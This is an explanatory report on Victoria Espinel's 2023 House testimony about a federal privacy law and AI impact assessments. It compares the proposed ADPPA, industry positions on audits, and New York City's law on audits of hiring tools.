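# Victoria Espinel's October 2023 House testimony on privacy law and AI impact assessments

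## The hearing, the witness and the privacy bill under discussion

On 18 October 2023 Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the software trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about privacy and artificial intelligence. She asked Congress for a national law on how companies collect and use personal data, and for a law requiring companies to assess AI systems used to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The United States had neither at the time. The year before, the subcommittee's parent committee had approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which dealt with privacy and, more briefly, with AI, but the full House never voted on it. Much of Espinel's testimony is advice on how to revise that bill.

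### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce is part of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (2023), from the committee's Democrats, lists five witnesses: Espinel; Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit; Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency; Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the Emerson Collective; and Clark Gregg, an actor and screenwriter from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. The Democrats and BSA give the hearing's subtitle as "Building the Foundation for the Use of Artificial Intelligence". The Republican majority's event page and Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023), a law firm's summary of that autumn's hearings, use "Setting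 the Foundation" instead.

The hearing was the first in a series on AI, in which subcommittees examined one sector at a time, including energy on 19 October and communications on 14 November. The full committee held its own hearing on 13 December. *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff memo, gave the background for that session. Privacy was a much more familiar topic. By BSA's count, this was the year's seventh hearing to discuss it, and Privacy World (2023) reported the same number from the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican.

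Quick action was unlikely because the House had no Speaker. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that it was "day 16" of the paralysis, in remarks the committee's Democrats published as *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation* (2023). A floor vote to elect a Speaker interrupted the hearing, according to LaCasse's *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations*, written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

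All the witnesses wanted a federal privacy law, and LaCasse reports that all of them supported the aims of the ADPPA. They differed on what should come next. Kak thought the bill's protections, combined with regulators' existing powers, could provide an adequate baseline without a separate AI statute. Leibowitz wanted a privacy law first and expected a comprehensive AI law to take several more years. Many committee members also put privacy first. According to MeriTalk, Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, argued that every kind of AI application depends on collecting "properly permissioned information".

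Espinel asked for both laws and did not want either to wait for the other. When a member asked about the importance of data protection, she agreed that AI made a privacy law more urgent and added that Congress also needed "legislation on high-risk uses of AI". She headed an industry association, yet she asked for more new legislation than Kak, who had come to warn about the industry's conduct. Kak, however, wanted a stricter rule on who should check a company's assessments.

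### Espinel and the companies behind her

In *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, Espinel (2023) disclosed that she was a member of the federal National AI Advisory Committee but said she was speaking only as BSA's chief executive. BSA, which now calls itself the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that make software for other organisations. The 40 members listed in her testimony include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday, as well as smaller, more specialised firms such as the engineering software company Bentley Systems. The list does not include Google, Meta, Amazon or OpenAI.

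Most of what these companies sell reaches the public through other businesses. One of Espinel's examples is the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which uses a platform from the BSA member Databricks to forecast demand and move medicines among nearly 9,000 shops. A person collecting a prescription deals with Walgreens and has probably never heard of Databricks. If something goes wrong with that person's data, or with a decision that software helped make, a law has to settle which company should have prevented it.

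Privacy law typically distinguishes between controllers and processors. A controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a service provider that handles the data on the controller's instructions. A retailer that stores its customer list on rented software is the controller of that list, and the software company is its processor. In the ADPPA, the controller is called a "covered entity" and the processor a "service provider". A company's role depends on the activity, so the same software company is a controller when it compiles its own marketing list.

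Espinel wanted AI law to draw a similar line between the developer, which builds an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans is a deployer. She separated the two because they know different things. A developer can describe the system's training data, known limitations and intended uses, but it generally cannot see what happens after a customer buys the system. The bank knows how its staff use the system, what human oversight there is and whether applicants complain. The two pairs of terms overlap but don't match exactly. A firm that sells a bank a model to run on the bank's own computers is a developer, but it may never handle an applicant's data and so may not be a processor.

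BSA's members have an obvious stake in how the law divides responsibility between suppliers and their customers. If suppliers were answerable for every use of their products, members would face claims over decisions they neither made nor saw, whereas dividing the duties leaves part of that exposure with their customers. But Espinel said that both developing and deploying AI should carry obligations, and told the subcommittee, "Our companies do both". By her account, every comprehensive state privacy law already contained the privacy distinction, so it did not originate with BSA. The commercial interest matters more to the question of how much each side must do, which dividing the roles does not settle.

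The main duty Espinel had in mind was the impact assessment, a company's documented review of the risks an AI system poses, how large the harms could be, and what the company did to reduce them. Companies already knew the method from privacy law, because Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia required assessments for activities such as selling personal data or targeting advertisements. BSA had also been promoting it for AI. In June 2021, after a year-long project with its members, the association published *Confronting Bias: BSA's Framework to Build Trust in AI*, a guide to finding and reducing unintended bias in an AI system, from design through use. It sets out a process for impact assessments and a collection of best practices. The guide was voluntary, and Espinel told the House that such documents "are not enough".

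Espinel had made the same requests to the Senate five weeks earlier. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official record of a subcommittee hearing on 12 September 2023, shows that she asked for standing risk management programmes, annual impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, and a public certification by each company that it had done both. She told the senators, "Do not wait." In the House, she could attach these requests to a bill that the House committee had already approved.

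### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

Congress had never passed a general consumer privacy law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the committee's formal report on the bill, describes the separate federal statutes that instead covered health records, school records, children under 13, genetic information and financial data. For everything else, people relied on the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices. To use that power, the agency has to prove either that consumers suffered a substantial injury that they could not avoid and that no benefit outweighs, or that a company broke its own promises about data. No federal law requires companies to make such promises.

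Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the committee took up the ADPPA in 2022, and 13 had them by the time Espinel testified. The committee worried about the cost of complying with many different laws. Its report cites an estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that the cost could exceed $1 trillion over ten years if every state passed its own law.

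The ADPPA's central provision, section 101, allows a company to collect, process or transfer personal data only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service that the person requested, or to pursue one of 17 permitted purposes. These include completing a transaction, checking a user's identity, honouring a warranty, responding to a security incident, preventing fraud, recalling a product, carrying out certain research in the public interest and, under certain conditions, advertising.

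A shop that asks for an address to deliver a coat, for example, can use it for that because delivery is part of the service the customer requested. It can also keep a record of the sale for the warranty, which is a permitted purpose. It can use the address for something new only if that use is on the list of permitted purposes. Under the "notice and consent" approach, by contrast, a company discloses its practices and treats the customer's acceptance as permission. Pallone told the hearing that relying on notice and consent alone was "wholly insufficient".

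Espinel told the subcommittee that a company could process personal data only for one of the 17 listed purposes. That slightly overstates the restriction, because section 101 also allows processing to provide a product the customer requested. But she was right that the list is important. Any other use would have to fall under one of the listed purposes, so a harmless use missing from the list would be unlawful.

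The bill set a stricter test for 16 categories of sensitive data, including health information, biometric information, precise location and private messages. A company could collect or process these only where "strictly necessary", and neither form of advertising on the list counted as a reason. The bill did not apply to de-identified data, publicly available information or most of the data that employers hold about their staff and job applicants.

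The bill would also have given people rights to see, correct and delete the data a company held about them. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) highlights the bill's compromises on two questions that had blocked earlier attempts. One was whether individuals could sue. The bill would have allowed them to, with some conditions, starting two years after enactment. The FTC, state attorneys general and state privacy authorities could also have enforced it. The other was preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The ADPPA would have overridden state laws that covered the same ground, including the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It would have preserved 16 categories of state law, such as general consumer protection law and rules on notifying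 people of data breaches, and a few named statutes, including the Illinois law on biometric data.

Preemption became a bigger issue after the committee's vote because more states passed comprehensive privacy laws. In 2022 a federal law on these terms would have replaced five such laws, and by October 2023 there were 13.

Pallone and Rodgers introduced the bill on 21 June 2022 with Bilirakis and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. The full committee approved it on 20 July. The official tally, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022), records 53 votes in favour, from 29 Democrats and 24 Republicans, and 2 against, from Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats. The committee's later report and the Congressional Research Service also give 53 to 2. Pallone, however, told the 2023 hearing that the result was 50 to 2 and repeated that figure at the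 energy hearing the next day. LaCasse's report also gives 50 to 2.

Despite that margin, the bill never received a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had criticised it for "major enforcement holes", and commentators doubted that the Senate would pass it. The action history in LegiScan's *US HB8152* ends on 30 December 2022, when the House committee filed its report and the bill went onto the House calendar. The Congress ended days later, so any later version had to be introduced as a new bill.

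All four of the bill's sponsors took part in the October 2023 hearing. Bilirakis and Schakowsky led the subcommittee for their parties, and Rodgers and Pallone led the full committee. Espinel was therefore proposing changes to the sponsors themselves, who had not yet reintroduced the bill several months into the new Congress. Her suggestions on AI started from section 207, which barred discriminatory uses of personal data and required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms.

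## What Espinel asked Congress to require, step by step

### The privacy requests

Espinel set three goals for a federal privacy law: rights for consumers, obligations for companies, and strong, consistent enforcement. She named the rights to access, correct and delete personal data. All 13 comprehensive state laws already gave people access and deletion, and 11 allowed correction, so Congress would mainly be extending existing rights to the rest of the country. Espinel wanted some limits on these rights, so that a company would not have to delete a record that another law requires it to keep, for instance. She also wanted the controller to answer requests, so that a shopper who wants her purchase history deleted could write to the retailer without having to find out which software company stores it.

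People may use other rights more than the three Espinel named. Kak (2023), in *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, reported that Walmart had received 55,351 requests under California's privacy law to stop selling personal information, compared with 16,375 for access and 2,542 for deletion. Espinel did not mention a right to stop sales, although she did not present her list as complete.

A company's obligations would depend on whether it acts as a controller or a processor. Espinel proposed that the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law. The FTC had already brought more than 150 privacy and data security cases, and she supported letting it fine first-time violators and write rules on specific points. She did not mention the lawsuits by individuals that the ADPPA would have allowed. According to the Association of American Universities' summary of the bill, injured people could have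 sought damages, injunctions and legal costs in federal court after notifying the FTC and their state's attorney general.

Espinel's first proposed change to the ADPPA was to expand its list of 17 permitted purposes and leave room for future uses, without creating an exception that undermined the bill's safeguards. She wanted the list to cover research that people had opted into. The bill allowed public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest, so a company's private study of willing customers might not have qualified. She also wanted it to cover testing for disparate impact, which means checking whether a product gives worse results to one group even if nobody intended it. Espinel did not say how future uses would be added. If companies could add purposes themselves, the list would no longer restrain them. Letting the FTC add purposes by rule would be safer and would fit with the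 rulemaking power she supported.

She also asked for changes to several provisions on service providers, which she said wrongly assumed that these companies look at all the data they hold. Contracts and technical safeguards often prevent that, and a law based on the assumption would give them a reason to start looking. She wanted the bill to recognise that service providers can also process data for the permitted purposes. Section 302, as reported by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requires a service provider to follow its customer's instructions and handle data only as far as the requested service needs. Her change could help a cloud company examine several customers' data to stop an attack, but it might also let the company process data for its own purposes, which normally makes a company a controller.

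Espinel also thought some of the definitions needed work. A "large data holder" was a company with annual revenue of at least $250 million that had handled data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000, in the past year. A service provider that cannot look at its customers' files may not know whether it has passed the sensitive-data threshold. Espinel also feared that the definition of a high-impact social media company would cover firms well outside social media. That looks like a smaller problem, because the definition covered only platforms with at least 300 million monthly users, run by companies with at least $3 billion in annual revenue and used mainly for user-generated content.

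The last change she asked for was to Section 207, which barred covered entities and service providers from using personal data in a way that denies people equal enjoyment of goods or services because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or disability. Espinel supported the aim but asked the committee to leave service providers out. Otherwise, she said, a provider could be liable for a customer's discriminatory decision when it could not know which data the customer had used.

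That is a fair objection for a company that only stores files. It is much weaker for a company that designs and runs the scoring model its customer relies on, because that company may have caused the discrimination. With service providers exempt, the person harmed could use section 207 only against the customer. Two other parts of the bill would still have applied to the provider, but a careless provider could comply with both and still sell a discriminatory product. One would have required it to evaluate the design of an algorithm it built for consequential decisions. The other would have required it to stop processing data once it actually knew that a covered entity had broken the law with that data.

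Espinel's change would also have left a gap in government work. The bill did not count public bodies as covered entities, but it counted their contractors as service providers. If a state agency used a vendor to screen applicants for a public service, section 207 as written would have applied to the vendor. Under Espinel's change, it would have applied to neither the agency nor the vendor, leaving the applicants to rely on other civil rights laws. The committee could have met her objection by exempting only providers that did not know of the discrimination and had no reasonable way to find out.

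### Bias testing and data minimisation

A company cannot tell whether its product treats racial groups differently unless it knows, or can estimate, the race of the people affected. The ADPPA classed race, colour, ethnicity and religion as sensitive data, so its "strictly necessary" test applied to them. The bill allowed the use of sensitive data for only 14 of its 17 permitted purposes, and none of the 14 mentioned bias testing. It did not list sex as sensitive data, so testing for sex discrimination would have faced only the bill's ordinary limits.

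Section 207 contained an exception for "self-testing to prevent or mitigate unlawful discrimination", but it lifted only the ban on discriminatory uses of data and did not permit companies to collect the data. A company might have argued instead that it needed the data to comply with a legal obligation, which was a permitted purpose. That argument would have been reasonable for a large data holder, because the bill required it to describe what it was doing about disparate impact, but weaker for a smaller company with no such duty. Espinel was therefore right that the bill did not clearly permit this testing, and an express permission would have removed the doubt.

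Quaadman (2023), writing to the committee for the US Chamber of Commerce after the hearing, complained more broadly about limits on data collection and warned of "profound consequences" for keeping AI outputs lawful and non-discriminatory. The letter quoted a Stanford University policy brief on the conflict between fairness and data minimisation, the rule that a company should collect, use and keep no more personal data than it needs.

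Kak considered data minimisation the most important part of the ADPPA. It protects people whether or not they have clicked "accept", which matters most where they cannot realistically refuse, as when an employer monitors its staff. It also limits the damage from a breach, because nobody can steal data that a company never collected. Her example was biometric records of Afghan citizens, held in American-managed databases, that the Taliban obtained. She also argued that the largest technology companies already hold the most data, and that smaller rivals will find it even harder to catch up if those companies can freely reuse it to train AI.

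Kak did not discuss an exception for bias testing, but her argument is compatible with a narrow one. A company could store race data separately, use it only for the test and then delete it. Kak and Espinel disagreed more about Espinel's request for a flexible list of purposes. The ADPPA already let a company use data collected for a product to develop or improve that product. Kak wanted firm limits on taking data from one context to train AI for another, and a flexible list could have allowed such reuse.

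### Whether privacy law had to come first

Kak doubted that Congress needed a separate AI law, at least for now. She told The Hill that people tend to assume "we're operating from a blank slate" when they already have many of the tools they need. In her testimony she argued that starting again would cause delay and give large companies more influence over the rules. Her best evidence came from Italy, where the regulator used privacy law to temporarily ban ChatGPT. It lifted the ban after OpenAI made changes, including letting users keep their conversations out of training. Kak did not rule out new AI rules, but she wanted Congress to strengthen existing law first and then see which harms it still missed.

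Leibowitz (2023), in *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation*, was less confident about existing law. He noted that the FTC can act against deception in commerce, but that a deceptive deepfake may not always count as commerce. He called privacy legislation a "critical first step", and LaCasse, reporting for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presents him as saying that it had to precede an AI law. In his written testimony, however, Leibowitz says that Congress "can and should" work on an AI framework at the same time, and he puts privacy first largely because the committee could finish that bill sooner. He also disclosed that he had invested in a privacy technology company and an AI compliance company.

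This puts his position fairly close to that of Espinel, who wanted Congress to pass both laws without delay. She argued that Congress could address existing AI risks while longer debates continued, and that the United States would lose influence if other governments wrote their rules first.

The text of the ADPPA gives her a better argument than either of these. The bill regulated algorithms only where they used the personal data it covered, and it excluded data that employers collect about job applicants solely for hiring. HR Policy Association (2022), an employers' group, had long lobbied for exclusions of this kind. Section 207 mentions access to employment, so it could have covered a website that targets job adverts at its users, but it would not have covered an employer's own screening of applicants. Kak herself listed hiring among the fields with well-documented bias. Congress would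 have left that gap open if it had passed the ADPPA and waited to see what the law missed.

### The AI duties in the order a company would meet them

Under Espinel's proposal, a company would first ask whether its AI system makes consequential decisions, meaning those about housing, employment, credit, education, access to physical places of public accommodation, healthcare or insurance. The duties would apply if the developer had designed the system specifically to make such decisions, or if a company used it to make them. A general-purpose chatbot would become high-risk if a landlord used it to choose tenants, but software that organises files or fills in forms for a person to check would not be considered high-risk.

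The ADPPA would instead have required impact assessments only from large data holders, and only where their use of an algorithm posed "a consequential risk of harm". It would have required design evaluations for algorithms meant to process personal data "in furtherance of a consequential decision". The bill's 40 definitions include neither phrase, so Espinel's list would have been clearer. Her proposal would also have covered more companies because it had no size threshold.

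Her wording may be narrower than the bill's in one respect, though. The bill covered algorithms that make a decision or help a person make one, whereas Espinel referred to systems that "make" decisions or "determine" eligibility. If software ranks applicants and a manager picks from the top of the list, the company could argue that the manager made the decision. A law that used her wording would need to settle this, or companies could avoid the duties by having an employee approve each result.

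The company would then work out whether it is the developer, the deployer or both. A developer would carry out a design evaluation, and a deployer would carry out an impact assessment. The ADPPA already provided for both documents. It would have required the developer to evaluate an algorithm's design, structure and inputs, including the training data, before deploying it. But it would also have required the company using the algorithm to provide a detailed description of the design process and training data. A bank that had bought its software, for example, would have had to get this information from the seller.

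Section 302 of the bill partly addressed the bank's problem by requiring a service provider to give its customer the design evaluation on reasonable request. This would not have helped a customer that ran purchased software on its own computers, since the seller might not be a service provider. Espinel's testimony includes no equivalent duty to share the evaluation, so a deployer could end up assessing a system while knowing little about how the developer trained it.

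Espinel's proposal would require both kinds of company to have a risk management programme with two parts: a governance framework of policies, procedures and staff, and a process for impact assessments that the company could repeat as its use of AI grew. Companies could meet the requirement by following the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, had published earlier that year. The programme was her clearest addition to the ADPPA, which required policies for reducing privacy risks and made larger companies appoint privacy and data security officers, but did not require a programme for AI. She left the programme's scope uncertain, because she wanted it to deal with risks "across AI systems" but also said that the legislation should focus on high-risk uses.

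Companies would have to conduct an impact assessment every year. The ADPPA also required annual assessments, starting within two years of enactment. These had to cover the algorithm's design, purpose, data and outputs, whether it was necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and the steps taken or planned to reduce harm. Espinel asked the committee to expand the content but did not list what to add. One addition would be measuring the size of possible harms, which she named as a purpose of assessments but the bill did not expressly require. The purposes she named do not include determining whether the algorithm is necessary, as the bill required, which could lead a company to conclude that it should not use the algorithm at all.

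Next, the company would publicly certify that it had met these requirements. The ADPPA would have required an executive of each large data holder to certify to the FTC every year that the company had internal controls reasonably designed to comply with the law. The executive would have had to review those controls within the 90 days before certifying. Espinel's certification would be public and would make the stronger claim that the company had complied. A false one would probably let the FTC bring a deception case under its existing powers. But she did not say who would sign it or how much checking they would have to do first.

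The company would have to produce its documents only if the FTC asked for them in "an appropriate investigation". This is weaker than the ADPPA, which would have required companies to send every impact assessment and design evaluation to the FTC within 30 days of finishing it, and to give copies to Congress on request. The FTC would have studied the documents and reported to Congress on good practice. Companies could have kept trade secrets out of any public version, and the FTC could have used what it learned only to enforce the ADPPA and existing consent orders. Espinel's proposal does not include the filing duty, though she did not explicitly ask the committee to drop it. Without that duty, the FTC could not search the assessments for problems that nobody had reported, because it would need some other reason to open an investigation first.

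### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores CVs and sends the best ones to a recruiter. In the first year, 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply. The tool selects 300 (30%) from the first group and 210 (21%) from the second. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under a common guideline in US employment practice at the time of the hearing, a ratio below 0.80 was a warning sign of discrimination. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to select 240 people from the second group, 30 more than it did.

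The vendor, as the developer, knows which CVs it used to train the tool, which groups appeared rarely in them and which kinds of job the tool was meant for. It may have tested the tool before selling it and found a ratio of 0.90 on its own sample. All of this belongs in the design evaluation. But the vendor generally does not know who applied to this employer or what happened to them.

The employer, as the deployer, knows the cut-off score it chose, how often recruiters overrule the tool and whether applicants have complained. It can also calculate the 0.70 ratio if it has recorded applicants' ethnicity. The ADPPA would not have stopped it from doing so, because the bill excluded applicant data, but that exclusion would not have covered a bank testing a loan model. The employer's impact assessment would record the ratio, the number of people affected and any remedy, such as a lower cut-off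 or a human review of rejected CVs.

Neither document would necessarily explain the result. The cause could be the training data, which the vendor controls, or the cut-off, which the employer controls. The vendor and employer would have to compare what they know to find out, and Espinel's proposal does not require them to do so.

Her testimony also does not set a pass mark, whether 0.80 or any other figure, or specify when a company must stop using a system. LaCasse reported for IAPP that Espinel, at the hearing, compared an impact assessment to a "report card" that would show a company which problems to address. There are reasons to avoid a single number. With ten applicants in each group, selecting three from one and two from the other gives a ratio of 0.67, even though the difference is only one person. A threshold for hiring would also make little sense for many healthcare decisions.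 The ADPPA's assessment had no pass mark either, but the bill's separate ban on discrimination could have made a bad result unlawful in the areas it covered. Kak wanted strict penalties for companies that fail to prevent the harms they find, and wanted companies to abandon systems whose design makes harm inevitable.

Under Espinel's proposal, the employer could record the 0.70, lower its cut-off slightly and truthfully certify that it had a risk management programme and had completed its annual assessment. Employment discrimination law would still apply to its hiring, but the FTC might never see the figure unless it opened an investigation.

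## Who should check a company's assessment

### The exchange at the hearing

At the October 2023 hearing, Jan Schakowsky asked Espinel and Kak how companies' impact assessments should be certified. Schakowsky supported the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a separate bill on automated decisions, and said she was glad that the ADPPA included many of its provisions. IAPP reported that she wanted to stop "untested and biased" systems from deciding who gets healthcare, housing or a job.

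Espinel replied that business software companies already assess their systems at every step of development and use red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail. She supported a legal duty to assess high-risk systems but opposed making companies hire outside auditors. She said there was "no accredited body" for such audits and no "commonly-agreed standard" for carrying them out. She presented this as a problem of timing, saying that some pieces were missing for third-party audits to work "effectively at the moment".

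Kak also supported impact assessments, but she worried about companies "grading their own homework". She wanted them to publish their assessments before releasing a system to consumers, and she did not want AI developers alone to choose the performance measures.

Kak's warning about "industry capture" concerned auditing standards. Even an independent auditor can apply a test that the industry wrote to suit itself. Her organisation had already argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that relying on audits could entrench the power of large technology companies. Besides the audits that Espinel opposed, Kak wanted the public to decide what any check measures and to see the result.

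Espinel's comparison with a report card does not answer this, because pupils do not normally write their own report cards. She also said that the report card "measures the intent of the system", which would be the wrong test for the hiring tool described earlier, because nobody intended that tool to select one ethnic group at 70% of the rate of another. Her written definition avoids this problem because it covers the size of possible harms.

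### The possible checks, from weakest to strongest

Congress could choose from several checks that fall between letting a company keep its assessment private and requiring a full outside audit. The table lists them roughly in order of strength, with Espinel's position in 2023 and what each check could reveal about the hiring tool.

| Check | Espinel's position | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
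| Internal record | Accepted | The 0.70 ratio, if the employer's staff calculate it |
| Public certification | Accepted | Little directly, though an employer that skipped the assessment would have to lie about it |
| FTC access during an investigation | Accepted | The 0.70 ratio and the employer's response, once something else has prompted the FTC to look |
| Routine filing with the FTC | Not requested | The 0.70 ratio without a complaint, and similar results at the vendor's other customers |
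| Publication | Not requested | The same results, with applicants, journalists and competing vendors able to read them |
| Independent audit | Opposed as a requirement | Mistakes or omissions in the employer's own calculation |

An internal check can involve more than the product team filling in a form. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, Espinel described companies where designated staff review every AI system and an internal board looks more closely at the riskier ones. The board can typically identify changes for engineers to make. Espinel did not answer Senator John Hickenlooper's question about how companies settle disagreements between the board and the engineers. Farley and Lansang (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, treat internal and third-party auditors as categories of AI auditor. An internal auditor could find the 0.70 ratio if the product team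 had missed it, but would still work for the company that wants to keep using the tool.

Routine filing of assessments with the FTC got little attention in the reported exchange, even though the ADPPA already required it. Filing does not require an auditing profession, because the company only sends the FTC a document it has already written. If 50 employers filed assessments of the same hiring tool, the FTC could compare them. Low ratios at nearly all 50 would point to the vendor's training data, while a low ratio at only one would point to that employer's cut-off score or its applicants. The FTC would need enough staff to read the filings, but Espinel's objections to auditors do not justify dropping the requirement.

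Kak's proposal to publish before release would suit the vendor's assessment better than the employer's. The vendor could publish the 0.90 ratio from its own sample before selling the tool, but the employer could not calculate its ratio of 0.70 until 2,000 people had applied. To reveal the difference, a law would need to require publication both before release and after each annual assessment.

Publishing an assessment also does not show whether its figures are right. Suppose the employer leaves 200 people from the second group out of its count because the software rejected their forms as incomplete. It would then report 210 selections from 800 applicants, or 26.25%. Dividing that by the first group's 30% gives 0.875, which is above the 0.80 guideline. A reader of the published assessment would see nothing wrong, but an auditor with the application records could notice the missing people.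 A private audit would not help applicants or the vendor's other customers, so the strongest arrangement combines publication with an audit.

Espinel told the House that the public "should be assured" that high-risk systems have been "thoroughly vetted". Under the checks she accepted, the public would have only the company's claim that a system had been vetted, unless the FTC investigated and disclosed its findings.

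### BSA's case against mandatory audits

BSA set out a fuller case on 9 April 2026, when Meghan Pensyl, one of its policy directors, testified to an Illinois Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl* (Pensyl, 2026), she called the field of AI auditing "still immature", citing another BSA paper in a footnote. She said that, unlike accounting, AI auditing had no professional body to certify auditors, and that its standards were still being developed. As a result, she said, the quality of auditors could vary greatly, and two audits of similar systems might not be comparable.

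Espinel also objected that auditors often need confidential business information, which could expose trade secrets, and may need large sets of personal data, which creates a privacy risk. She said that giving them access to the AI system itself could create a security risk. She had already raised trade secrets and privacy in her written answers to Senator Ted Cruz after the September 2023 hearing, where she said that internal assessments can use information that is difficult to show third parties for those reasons. BSA's opposition was therefore never based only on the lack of standards and accreditation that she stressed in the House.

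Audit quality could improve over time if a licensing body tested auditors and removed the bad ones, and a common method would make their results comparable. But few people will train for a profession with few clients, so if Congress waits for the profession to mature before requiring audits, it could wait a very long time. It could instead pass the requirement with a start date several years away. Chowdhury, who ran the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called in testimony to the House Science Committee for investment in independent auditing and legal protection for it.

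In accounting, the audit requirement came before general auditing standards. Congress required companies selling shares to the public to have independent audits in 1933, and the profession adopted those standards only in the late 1940s. But states had already been licensing accountants for decades when Congress acted, and no state licenses AI auditors. This history supports requiring AI audits before every standard is settled, but it also suggests setting up some form of licensing first.

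The lack of a standard is also an awkward argument for BSA to make against audits, because a company needs a standard to assess itself, as Espinel proposes. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Rob Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, said that without specific standards for measuring and evaluating models "it will not be possible to implement regulations effectively". If nobody agrees on how to measure bias in a hiring tool, an employer can pick the measure that makes its tool look best.

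Cruz feared that AI assessments would resemble federal environmental reviews, which by his figures average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years. Espinel replied that Congress could limit a developer's assessment to a core set of information: the system's intended use and known limitations, its likely high risks and the steps taken to reduce them, the type of training data, and a summary of testing before sale. An outside auditor could start with the same short list of things to check.

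Accreditation would help less with access. Auditors could lose their licence for leaking a trade secret, but they would still have to see it. How serious this is depends on the audit. To check the hiring tool's ratio, an auditor needs only 2,000 rows showing each applicant's group and whether the tool selected them, not names, CVs or the vendor's source code. The auditor could examine these records on the employer's premises. Finding out why the ratio is low might require the training data or the model, and BSA's concerns are much stronger in that case.

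Other arrangements could reduce the risk in those cases. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Chowdhury (2023) recommended "secure model access" for trusted third parties. An auditor might, for example, send test CVs through the tool without receiving a copy of it. BSA has also accepted limits on secrecy, since Espinel would let the FTC read assessments during an investigation. Pensyl is right that internal assessments avoid these problems, but they do so by keeping outsiders from seeing the evidence.

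### New York City's experience with audits

New York City began requiring independent audits of some hiring tools before there was an accredited profession to do them. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer cannot use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

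The city dealt with the missing standard by writing a formula into its rules. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the same ratio as in the hiring example. Like Espinel's proposal, the law sets no pass mark. The ratio is a narrow measure, because it does not test whether the tool picks good employees or treats disabled applicants fairly. But the rules show that a public authority can define a measure, as Kak wanted, without waiting for the industry to agree on one.

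Few employers appear to have published the documents that the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs do. An employer that decides its recruiters still make the final choice does not have to publish an audit or explain why. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

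Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply. The published audits are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they come only from employers that chose to treat themselves as covered.

The New York State Comptroller's office later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. Its *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, yet three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about these tools were misdirected.

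The two studies show that an audit requirement achieves little if companies can decide that it does not apply to them and the regulator rarely checks. They do not show that audits fail to find bias when companies carry them out. They also do not show that self-assessment works better, because neither study compared New York's employers with similar employers who had to assess themselves. The 155 students could look for audits, and researchers could count the missing ones, only because the law required employers to publish them. They could not have checked private assessments this way.

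Espinel's proposal would share these weaknesses, because it covers only systems that "make" decisions and relies on FTC investigations, which might well begin with complaints. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored the application, let alone that it scored other members of the same group badly. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring employers to file a short explanation when they decide that the law does not cover a hiring tool they use.

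### Audit standards and the new Illinois requirement

Audit standards have developed unevenly since the House hearing. Strayer had told the Senate that international standards bodies were working on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. They published it in December 2023. In July 2025 they added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, introduced a credential in AI auditing in 2025.

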